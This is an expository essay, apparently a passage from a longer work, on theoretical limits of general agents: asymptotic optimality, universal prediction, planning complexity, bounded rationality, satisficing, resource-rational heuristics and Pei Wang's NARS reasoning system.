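An agent in an unfamiliar environment can't act optimally from the start, because it first has to learn how the environment works. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) examines whether a single agent could eventually become optimal in every computable environment. At each moment, Lattimore and Hutter compare the agent's expected future reward with what the best policy for that environment would earn from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap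 shrinks to zero in every environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero in every environment, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

They proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard under any computable method of discounting future rewards. Their proof involves two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up always earns 0.5 and down earns nothing, so an agent that becomes optimal there must eventually stop making long runs of downs. The second environment is the same until that point, but afterwards a long enough run of downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. The agent never makes such a run, so it never finds out that it is in the second environment and keeps earning at most 0.5 per action.

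The required length of the run depends on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, 29 downs in a row are enough. On a scale where full reward forever is worth 1, always choosing down is then worth about 0.75, so the gap never closes.

An agent that makes some of its choices at random can escape this trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe Inq, an agent that meets the strong standard in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. They assume only that Inq does not become ever more far-sighted as it ages. Inq sometimes goes on "expeditions", sequences of actions that it expects to be as informative as possible, and it does so less often as it has less to learn. An agent whose probability of exploring shrinks towards zero can still explore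 infinitely often, for example if that probability is 1/*t* in round *t*. Such an agent never reaches a point after which it is certain not to try a long run of downs. The 2011 proof therefore does not rule out an agent that becomes optimal everywhere.

But nobody could build Inq, because it is incomputable. For any computable deterministic agent, there is a computable environment that computes the agent's next action and rewards only a different one. The agent never receives a reward, while another policy would receive the full reward in every round. Lattimore and Hutter used this construction to prove that no computable deterministic agent meets even the weak standard. According to Cohen and colleagues, a simple modification of the argument shows that no computable agent, random or not, can meet the strong standard.

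Incomputable agents can meet the weak standard in some cases. Lattimore and Hutter constructed one that does so when future rewards are discounted by a fixed percentage per round. It goes through a list of possible environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits everything it has seen so far. It also explores at random from time to time, in bursts that grow longer. They also found a discount rule under which no deterministic policy meets the standard, computable or not. Under this rule, an agent in round *t* gives the next *t* rounds half of the total weight it places on the future. To find a hidden reward, it might have to explore for as many rounds as it has already completed, and doing so repeatedly would take up too much of its time.

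AIXI fails the weak standard too. Hutter had conjectured that it would pass, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior misleads AIXI only because the starting weights are badly chosen, whereas Orseau's result holds for any fixed starting weights and for any agent that maximises expected reward as AIXI does.

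Meeting these standards does not guarantee that an agent is useful. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that kills itself in the first round is asymptotically optimal, since no policy could earn any reward afterwards. The standards also set no deadline for performing well, and Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice people care about results much sooner. They add that the environment that defeats a computable agent is about as complex as the agent, and that the world does not generally seem to be designed to defeat agents. Other learning agents are an exception, because two of them could keep trying to outguess each other forever.

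### A sequence to defeat every predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) used a similar construction to study prediction. A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each digit before seeing it. It has learned the sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Legg allows unlimited time, memory and data, so this tests universal learnability in principle.

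Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever binary digit has come up more often so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. It fails on the sequence in which every digit is the opposite of its guess. Its first guess is 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0, and the tie makes it guess 0 again. The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a simple pattern that this predictor gets wrong every time. The same method works against any computable predictor, and the program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor itself. Adding randomness doesn't help much, because the predictor does no better than a coin toss when each digit is the one it gave the lower probability.

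This result conflicts with a literal reading of Hassabis's claim that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, because no fixed, computable learner can discover every computable pattern by observation. The claim is true in another sense, since a universal computer can run any program it is given. Anyone who defines generality as the ability to learn anything therefore has to say whether being given the program counts as learning, or else restrict what there is to learn.

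Legg also showed that greater generality requires greater complexity. For any *n*, some predictors can learn every sequence whose shortest program has at most *n* bits, but each of these predictors needs a program of roughly *n* bits or more itself. The size need not be an obstacle, since GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but some of those bits must hold information that no predictor could learn by watching the sequence. In Legg's construction, this information is the exact number of programs up to *n* bits long that produce digits forever.

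For any consistent system of axioms, there is a value of *n* above which no one can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of up to *n* bits. Legg puts this limit at around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable systems. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the earlier result that it must be complex. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

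### Hard planning problems in familiar environments

None of these results accounts for the time and memory that computation requires. An agent can fail for lack of either, even when it knows its environment perfectly. Wolpert and Macready contrast their statistical approach with complexity theory, much of which studies the resources a problem requires in the worst case.

Planning is a standard example. STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s, describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. An action is possible only when certain facts hold, and it changes some facts. The task is to find a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. With *n* facts there are up to 2^*n* situations, and even the shortest plan can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, 20 discs require 1,048,575 moves.

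PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. STRIPS planning is PSPACE-hard, which means that a program can quickly translate any problem in PSPACE into a planning problem. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

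The proof of PSPACE-hardness translates one problem into another and does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers had used the hypothesis to estimate more precisely how long hard problems must take, and those estimates, including any for planning, have lost their support. But an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far too slow to be useful.

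The result applies even to deciding whether any plan exists, so it limits universal competence as well as optimality. But it concerns only the worst cases, and many kinds of planning are much easier. Suppose a robot has to rearrange towers of blocks into new towers. It can put every block that is out of place, or above one that is, on the table and then build the new towers. This moves each of those blocks at most twice, and any plan would have to move each at least once, so the robot never needs more than twice the minimum number of moves. But finding the minimum is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it in every case.

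### Is generality relative to a set of tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that it makes no sense to call a system an AGI without specifying a distribution of tasks, meaning how likely each task is to come up. The definition has nine requirements, including breadth, transfer of skills between tasks, and robustness. Whether an agent meets them depends on the family of tasks, their distribution, the measure of performance and the resources available.

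Because the definition refers to a distribution of tasks, whether an agent counts as an AGI naturally depends on which distribution is chosen. Majumdar proves this by comparing a distribution containing a single task that the agent does well with another containing a single task that it does badly. The agent is an AGI relative to the first and not the second. But a definition that can count a system as general because it does one task well does not capture what people mean by generality. A definition can also fix one distribution, as Legg and Hutter did with their weights, so that the answer doesn't vary.

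Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop an agent from counting as an AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose an AGI may fail at up to 5% of tasks, and an agent fails at 1%. If no set of tasks changes in probability by more than four percentage points, the agent will still fail at no more than 5% and meet the breadth requirement. Only an agent at the limit is as fragile as Majumdar suggests. A theorem about robustness has a related flaw, because its last step is valid only if the definition allows no failures.

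Another of Majumdar's theorems is correct but does not support the conclusion drawn from it. Across all possible distributions over a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest average score equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar infers that no system can be an AGI independently of the distribution. But an agent that does well enough at every task in the set will do well enough under every distribution.

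Majumdar's last argument is that no program can reliably certify which systems are AGIs, and that a system can't reliably certify itself either. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given type of behaviour. But the theorem covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If the tasks are finite in number and each has a time limit, an examiner can in principle run the agent on all of them. If there are too many, the examiner can use a random sample instead. An agent that fails at 1% of tasks has only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks in a random sample.

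Majumdar is right that a claim of generality means little until we know which tasks and resources it refers to. But a forecaster can specify both, so this doesn't make forecasts of AGI the "category errors" Majumdar calls them.

### What a single learner can still do

Narrower classes of problems allow positive results. Lattimore and Hutter note that a computer with a source of random numbers could run their exploring agent for a class of environments if some program could list them all. One such class contains environments with finitely many states, fixed rules for moving between them, and rewards that are fractions. It includes mazes of every size, and any board game against a fixed opponent with limited memory.

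Legg found that the sequences that defeat every simple predictor take an extremely long time to compute. A single short program can learn to predict every sequence whose *n*th digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to reach. This limit allows about 10³⁰¹ steps for the thousandth digit, far more than any physical computer could carry out. After reading *n* digits, the predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each, and predicts with the first one on a fixed list that matches what it has read.

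So a universal learner is possible in principle for practically anything that a real machine could generate. Legg's version is far too slow to use, because after only 100 digits it could need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. A useful system would have to learn much faster, which would require giving up some of this range. The theorems show that no agent we could build can be the best, or even adequate, in every computable environment, but they allow one that is good at a very wide range of structured problems. How wide that range can be depends largely on how much structure real problems share, which Goldblum and colleagues tried to measure.

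## Whether intelligence requires optimal decisions

In most of the theorems above, no agent can be the best everywhere because it does not know which environment it is in. But even an agent that knows its environment perfectly may lack the time to find the best plan, as the results on planning showed. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about what such an agent should aim for, since finding the best decision can take more effort than the decision is worth.

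### Maximising expected utility

According to the classical theory of rational choice, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that expresses how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*).

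The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two gambles in which a person either loses €10 or wins €20. In the first, winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble is worth €5 on average. In the second, losing is twice as likely as winning, so the average is zero. Someone who only wants money should prefer the first.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility whenever its preferences between gambles meet three conditions. It must rank all gambles consistently, so that if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it also prefers P to R. If it ranks Q between P and R, it must consider some lottery with P and R as prizes exactly as good as Q. And if it prefers P to Q, it must still do so when each gamble has the same chance of being replaced by R. The theorem describes the pattern of the agent's choices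 and does not require the agent to calculate anything.

The agent goes by its own probabilities, so it can choose rationally and still lose, as AIXI can. But those probabilities must be consistent with each other and with everything that follows logically from what the agent knows. No finite reasoner can guarantee this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who considered a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking them for consistency by brute force means going through all 2¹⁴⁰ (about 1.4 × 10⁴²) combinations of true and false, which would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes these combinations as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.) Better methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

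### The cost of thinking

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, raised a related problem in 1967. Suppose someone has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, they would have to compute the digit, since it follows from the definition of π, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for such costs. He suspected, but could not prove, that accounting for them would lead to paradox.

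The same difficulty affects AI. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that takes the best action at every moment. Real agents need time to compute their choices, so none can be perfectly rational outside trivial environments. AI researchers had mostly settled for programs that eventually find the choice that was best when they started deliberating. A chess program of this kind will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose every tournament game on time.

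One remedy, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good in 1971, is for a rational agent to maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort spent deliberating. But the agent then has to find the best amount of deliberation, and Russell and Subramanian point out that this is often harder than the original problem. For example, a driver might wonder whether ten minutes with a map would save more than ten minutes on the road. To be sure, the driver would have to study the map. A rough estimate would be quicker, but the driver would then have to decide how much effort to put into it. At some point, any agent has to stop thinking without having calculated that this was the best time to stop.

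### Looking for a good enough option

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, proposed that an agent could choose without searching for the best option. He saw no evidence that people in any complex situation perform the calculations that classical theories of rational choice require. Simon's agent examines its options one after another and takes the first that is satisfactory. The threshold for a satisfactory outcome, or "aspiration level", rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the agent will usually find something it can accept. Simon named this strategy satisficing in 1956. The agent stops early because searching is difficult, whereas some proposals for safe AI would limit an optimiser on purpose.

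A satisficer needs to know much less than an optimizer, as selling a house shows. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Simon proved that the best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose there is one offer on each of three days, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third. The third day's offer averages $16,000, so this is the best acceptance price on the second day. The same reasoning gives about $16,700 for the first. Calculating these prices requires the probabilities of all future offers. A satisficing seller instead starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts the price, "without ever making probability calculations".

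Looking for a good enough move instead of the best one can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. In two test positions, he looked only for clearly won positions and for moves that might lead to them, and he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each test.

Satisficing is a less complete standard than expected utility because it does not determine how high the aspiration level should be. Even a seller who accepts any offer is satisficing. Simon conceded that deciding which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. An agent that knew what resources it would need to find more options could calculate how long to search, but Simon's main point was that agents generally do not know this. When they do, the two approaches can agree.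 *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) cites a proof that satisficing is the best strategy for certain problems in which gathering information uses up resources.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian kept the idea of an optimum but applied it to programs, since programs are what a designer actually controls. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

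*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

where *M* is the machine, *E* is a set of possible environments with a probability for each, and *V* is the expected utility of everything that happens when *M* runs program *l* there. "Argmax" means the program with the highest *V*, out of all those that *M* can run. Perfect rationality uses the same *V* but takes the maximum over all policies, including those that no program could carry out in time.

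The formula needs no separate term for time spent thinking, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. If a chess program thinks for too long, it loses on time and *V* falls. The agent doesn't have to work out how long to think either, because its program can contain any rule for stopping, and the best program is the one whose rule works best overall. The designer has to do the difficult calculation instead, and it is no easier. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must play chess at least as well as any other under tournament rules, but Russell and Subramanian could not say which.

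They could identify the best program for much simpler machines. One of their models resembles a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. The machine has several procedures for choosing an action, and when time runs out it uses the best answer it has so far. Suppose one procedure takes two seconds and scores 0.2 on average, a second takes five seconds and scores 0.5, and a third takes seven seconds and scores 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the seven-second procedure finishes in time in only 30% of cases and averages 0.21 overall. The five-second procedure finishes in half the cases and averages 0.25, and no combination of the three does better. In a simulation of the mail sorter, a well-chosen sequence of procedures scored about 7% higher than the best single one when about six letters arrived per minute,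 with no extra computing power.

Strict bounded optimality is probably too difficult to establish for more complex programs. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as any other program on the original machine, provided the environments are complex enough. They describe a program that meets this standard whatever the deadline. It runs a series of procedures, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the last. In the example with three procedures, it needs a machine four times as fast.

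Bounded optimality does not measure intelligence, because even an extremely limited machine can achieve it. If a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal. A thermostat could therefore meet the standard, while a person who would do slightly better with different habits does not.

### The mind as an efficient compromise

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. They treat a heuristic, or mental shortcut, as "resource-rational" if it has the highest value of

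E[*u*(result)] − E[cost]

among all the heuristics that a person's brain can carry out. The first term is the expected utility of the resulting judgment or decision. The second is the expected cost of the time and mental resources that the heuristic uses up, which the person could have spent on something else.

Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most everyday decisions, so people do not have to solve this equation themselves. Because these processes are also limited, Lieder and Griffiths don't expect human heuristics to be perfect. They present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, and explicitly not as a new standard for judging people.

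A researcher who uses the method assumes a set of mental operations and how much time and effort each takes, derives the best heuristic and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher can revise the assumptions and try again. This flexibility is useful but risky, because a researcher with enough freedom to adjust the assumed time and effort can make almost any behaviour look rational. Independent evidence about how much time and effort the operations take would reduce the risk. The method can also reveal faults in people's decisions. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people judged which way dots were moving and earned points for speed as well as accuracy. People collected more evidence before answering than the best possible strategy required.

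### How many samples to take

A driver must choose between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. The driver can imagine how the traffic might be, and each imagined case, or sample, points to the faster route with probability 0.7. The driver takes the route that most samples point to. With one sample, the driver picks the faster route 70% of the time. With three samples, at least two must be right, which has probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. With five samples, the probability of picking the faster route is 0.837.

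Now suppose the right choice is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and each sample has a cost.

| Samples | Chance of choosing correctly | Net value at 0.05 a sample | Net value at 0.01 a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | **0.650** | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.787 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.372 | **0.812** |

If each sample carries a penalty of 0.05, taking one sample is best, because going from one to three adds 0.084 to the chance of being right but 0.10 to the total penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 per sample, five samples are better than one or three, and eleven are best, because taking more would add less to the chance of being right than to the total penalty.

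These are the best fixed numbers of samples. A driver who can stop as soon as two samples agree is right as often as one who always takes three, but needs only 2.42 samples on average. With 0.05 deducted per sample, this gives a net value of 0.663, which is higher than the value of taking one sample. So the best strategy depends on which strategies the agent can carry out, as in Russell and Subramanian's definition.

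Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, used a similar calculation to explain a puzzle about human judgment. When people guess the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, the middle guess is close to the statistically ideal one. But individual guesses vary about as widely as real baking times, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. Some psychologists concluded that people do not reason statistically. Vul and colleagues instead asked how many samples a person should take to earn the most over a long series of decisions.

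In their model, the only drawback of taking a sample is the time it takes. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, needs one second to act on each decision, and earns $1 for every correct choice between two options. Guessing at random gives 100 decisions and about $50. If a sample also takes a second, taking one before each decision leaves time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would earn only $50. With no penalty for mistakes, sampling is worthwhile only if acting takes at least twice as long as taking a sample. If a mistake costs as much as a correct choice earns, a single sample is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. Even with more efficient stopping rules or as many as 32 options, very few samples were best across a wide range of ratios of acting time to sampling time.

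The probabilities in their model mean something slightly different from those in the driver's case. Samples come from the person's own beliefs about an uncertain world, so at 0.7 even a perfect reasoner would be right only 70% of the time. A person who takes one sample makes the same choice as the perfect reasoner 70% of the time, but the correct choice only 58% of the time. Taking five samples raises the chance of a correct choice to about 63%, so extra thinking helps even less than in the table.

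Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples people take by reanalysing 25 published studies, not by running a new experiment. In these studies, people repeatedly chose between two options with random payoffs. The researchers estimated the number of samples from how often people chose the better option, and found that it was higher in studies with higher stakes, with a correlation of 0.61. This fits their theory but is weak evidence for it. The studies differed in many other ways, and both the stakes and the estimated number of samples depend partly on how often the better option paid off, which could account for some of the correlation. They also suggest that ten is a realistic ratio of acting time to sampling time, but admit that this is speculation.

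A few samples can also miss a rare disaster. In Russian roulette, one chamber in six holds a bullet. A player who imagines one outcome misses the bullet five times out of six, and a player who imagines five still misses it 40% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might guard against this by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they happen. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea and argues that the human tendency to overestimate how likely such events are may be a rational use of limited time.

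### When a simple rule predicts better

In the sampling example, more thinking always makes a decision more accurate, and only the resources it uses limit how much is worthwhile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others go further in their theory of ecological rationality. They hold that simple heuristics work well because they exploit the structure of the environments where people use them, and that a rule that ignores information is sometimes more accurate than one that uses all of it.

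A simple rule can predict better than a fuller model when data are scarce. For example, a commuter has timed two bus routes on four trips each and wants to predict their average times. The true averages are 30 and 32 minutes, and single trips vary with a standard deviation of five minutes. The fuller model calculates a separate average for each route, with a typical error of 2.5 minutes. The simple rule uses the average of all eight trips for both routes, with a typical error of 2.0 minutes. Combining the routes biases each prediction by one minute, but it reduces chance variation because the average includes twice as many trips. With 20 trips on each route, the fuller model has the smaller error, 1.1 minutes against 1.3.

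The simple rule therefore does better only while data are scarce and the routes are similar, and it can't help the commuter choose the faster route. The classical ideal, a reasoner who knew in advance how much bus routes tend to differ, would predict slightly better than either method by using an estimate between the separate averages and the common one. But the commuter may not have that knowledge, which the simple rule doesn't need.

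Real heuristics also seem to work well when data is scarce. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, studied rules that decide using a single piece of information, several pieces considered one at a time, or a count that weights every piece equally. A rule of the first kind might guess which of two houses costs more by comparing only their floor areas. They found that a few examples are enough to make substantial progress in learning these rules.

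### Judging decisions and having intelligence

Intelligence does not require even bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine can run. Defenders of optimality can accept the earlier objections and reply that bounded optimality is still optimality. A finite agent can indeed meet this standard, since some program is always the best for its machine. But older versions of Stockfish could already beat every human, and they were not bounded-optimal, since newer versions beat them on the same computer.

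They can also defend the classical ideal as a way to rank real agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to physics, where a frictionless model describes an impossible situation but still shows how force and acceleration are related. On this view, a careful adult reasons better than a child because the adult checks more beliefs for consistency, even though nobody can check them all. The encyclopedia also gives the objection that physicists later add friction to their models, while many philosophers treat the ideal reasoner as the final answer.

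A ranking of agents by how close their choices are to ideal can be the reverse of a ranking by results. In the sampling example, if each sample lowers a driver's payoff by 0.05, a driver who takes five samples finds the faster route more often than one who takes a single sample, but ends up worse off. An unreachable standard can still rank agents fairly if it counts everything they use up in making decisions, including the time spent thinking. The Legg-Hutter score leaves out thinking time, because its environments do not change while the agent computes.

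Even if a standard for decisions is fair, an agent need not meet it to be intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction for arithmetic. The axioms of arithmetic determine which answers are correct, but they do not describe how people do sums or how a teacher should explain them. A pupil who makes mistakes is still doing arithmetic. Likewise, a decision can be a mistake under expected utility theory without implying that whoever made it lacks intelligence. People systematically violate the theory's axioms, yet they are the standard example of intelligent beings.

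Intelligence requires some success in choosing, because an agent whose actions had no connection with its goals or information would not be intelligent under any definition in this debate. Cherniak accordingly proposed a "minimal rationality", which sets a lower limit on a rational agent's reasoning ability, and Wang's "relative rationality" judges decisions by the knowledge and resources the agent had. A definition of AGI can set its own minimum, such as the performance of the median adult on a broad range of tasks. A system could meet that minimum and still often fail to make the best decision it could.

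## Intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Bounded optimality accepts a machine's limits but still requires the best program that the machine can run. Pei Wang drops the requirement of optimality. In Wang's view, people need intelligence because they have to act without knowing enough and without time to consider everything, so a theory that assumes those limits away is no longer about intelligence. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", an idea that goes back to Wang's work in 1995. A system with these limits can never be sure that its answer is the best one, and the definition does not require it to succeed at every task.

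Wang contrasts intelligence with ordinary computing, in which a programmer specifies the right output for every input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and runs the algorithm. This fails if the problem has no exact specification, if nobody knows an algorithm for it, or if the algorithm takes too long. Someone choosing a career faces all three difficulties at once, and most people still manage to choose one. Wang wants machines that can cope in the same way.

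### Four criteria for a definition

A dictionary definition records how people use a word. Wang is looking for a working definition, which gives researchers a goal, and judges the candidates by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up for the concept of probability:

- Similarity: the definition should fit the clearest ordinary uses of the word. Normal adults must count as intelligent, animals and aliens must be able to, and a program that sorts lists must not.
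- Exactness: it should draw a clear line without relying on equally vague words, such as "mind" or "thinking".
- Fruitfulness: it should guide the design of AI systems and help to solve existing problems.
- Simplicity: it should pick out a few essential features that explain many others.

The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, does badly on similarity if we treat it as a definition, because an intelligent alien could fail it. Another common approach defines AI by the problems that only human minds can solve, but each problem drops out of the definition as soon as a computer solves it.

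Wang admits that the criteria can conflict and that researchers will weigh them differently. Someone who wants to compare agents on a scale might care most about exactness, while someone who wants to build a machine might care most about fruitfulness. The criteria can therefore show what a definition is good for, but not that it is the correct one, and Wang accepts that no working definition of AI is the correct one.

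### Finite, in real time and open to any task

For Wang, a system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can run that procedure. An intelligent system normally lacks one or the other, which Wang expresses as three conditions.

The system must be finite, so its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any period. Every real machine is finite, but Wang also requires the system to manage its own shortages. When a computer's disk is full, the user usually decides what to delete, as Wang points out in his online chapter *Intelligence under restriction*.

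The system must work in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value the longer it takes. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds has no answer to give after two, and its answer doesn't improve if the user waits seven.

Finally, the system must be open. It cannot refuse a task or new information because of its content, even if the task is beyond its present skills or the information contradicts its beliefs. Its senses and language still restrict the form of what it can take in.

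The openness condition most clearly separates Wang's definition from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, which influenced it. A system with limited resources can still have enough for everything it does if it accepts only easy tasks. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but it needs no more because it only does sums. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses also has all the resources it needs. Although neither ever makes a mistake, neither has any intelligence by Wang's definition.

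This condition is also the closest Wang comes to requiring universality, since it covers every task the system's language can express. But the system only has to respond reasonably to each task, which may mean giving a poor answer.

Wang holds that knowledge and resources are insufficient when the system starts on a task, before it has worked out what to do. This answers the possible objection that any system that completes a task must have had enough of both. The conditions also describe the system's overall situation, so an intelligent system can find some tasks easy.

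### Relative rationality

For Wang, adaptation means using past experience to predict the future and to divide limited resources among unlimited demands. It happens within the lifetime of a single system, unlike the evolution of a species. The term refers to an attempt to do this, whether or not it succeeds. For example, a gardener who plants beans in April because the last ten Aprils were free of frost might lose them all to frost in the eleventh year. The decision was still adaptive under Wang's definition, because it was based on the experience the gardener had at the time.

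Together with the three conditions, this gives what Wang calls relative rationality, which means getting the best result that the available knowledge and resources allow. In both Wang's account and the classical theory of rational choice, a rational agent can still get a bad result through bad luck. But the classical theory requires the agent to have consistent probabilities, while Wang requires only that it try to reduce the inconsistencies it finds. Wang also doesn't assume any particular probability that the future will resemble the past.

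The word "best" seems to reintroduce optimality. Bounded optimality defines "best" exactly, but only relative to a given list of environments and their probabilities. Wang's system has no such list and builds its solutions as it goes. This is closer to what a person or robot faces in an unfamiliar place, but it makes the standard harder to apply. Two observers who knew everything the gardener knew could still disagree about whether planting in April was the best use of that knowledge.

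According to Wang, intelligence is not always an advantage. In an environment that hardly changes, fixed responses are simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one, nothing works. Intelligence helps when the environment changes, but slowly enough for experience to remain useful.

### How NARS reasons

Wang has spent three decades building the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on these principles. Its designers supply a language, a set of small inference steps and a way of choosing between them. NARS combines these steps afresh for each task instead of following a procedure written for that kind of problem. "Non-axiomatic" means that new experience can revise any of its beliefs about the world, most of which also come from experience.

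Its "truth-values" measure how much support a belief has from past evidence. If *w* is the total amount of evidence and *w*⁺ is the part in favour, the two numbers in a truth-value are

frequency = *w*⁺ / *w* and confidence = *w* / (*w* + 1).

(The 1 is a setting a designer can change.) After nine observations that all support a belief, its frequency is 1 and its confidence is 0.9. After a single supporting observation, its frequency is also 1, but its confidence is only 0.5.

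Suppose NARS has stored the statements that swans are birds and that swans swim, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, and someone asks whether birds swim. The rule for induction, which generalises from cases, multiplies the two confidences to get the amount of evidence, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. All of this evidence is positive, so the answer has frequency 1 and confidence 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. A confidence of 0.9 represents nine observations, but nine observations of swans provide less than one unit of evidence about birds, because swans are only one kind of bird.

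Then NARS considers robins. It is equally confident that they are birds and that they don't swim. By the same rule, this adds 0.81 units of evidence against the idea that birds swim. NARS pools the two results, which come from different observations:

| Evidence considered | In favour | Total | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swans | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Swans and robins | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

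The confidence rises even though the evidence is now evenly divided, because confidence measures the amount of evidence, not whether it supports the statement. Deduction gives firmer conclusions. From "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, NARS derives "robins are animals" with frequency 1 and confidence 0.81.

A single probability of 0.5 would not show whether the evidence was balanced or absent. This isn't a decisive argument against probability theory, because a statistician can record the amount of evidence by giving a probability to each possible proportion of birds that swim. Wang's other reason for using a different measure is that a system short of time cannot guarantee that its beliefs are consistent, as the axioms of probability require.

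The answer NARS gives also depends on how long it works on the question. It works on many tasks at once, some from users and some from its own reasoning, and cannot finish them all, so it divides its time among them according to priorities based on experience. If the question about birds has a low priority, NARS may answer after considering only swans. If the question comes up again while it is considering robins, the answer may be different. NARS also forgets things to save time and space. Wang argues that several well-known human biases appear in NARS for the same reason they appear in people, and that they are unavoidable for a system that has to adapt with too little knowledge and time.

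Wang concludes that NARS does not solve problems by computation, since the same question need not lead to the same process or the same answer. But a bank's computer also gives different answers to the question "What is my balance?", and that does not make it intelligent. The answers have to change because the system is learning. NARS also runs on an ordinary computer, and Wang accepts that each of its steps follows an algorithm, so Legg's proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence applies to NARS as much as to any other program.

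The definition has led to a research programme. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists papers on medical diagnosis in 2011 and causal inference in 2024, and a second edition of a book on the logic of NARS in 2025. The programme's success is harder to judge. Wang advises against using NARS for any job that already has an efficient program, and holds that success at one such job would measure its training more than its intelligence. This position follows from the definition, but it also rules out the easiest way to check whether the definition leads to better machines.

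### The dispute with Legg and Hutter

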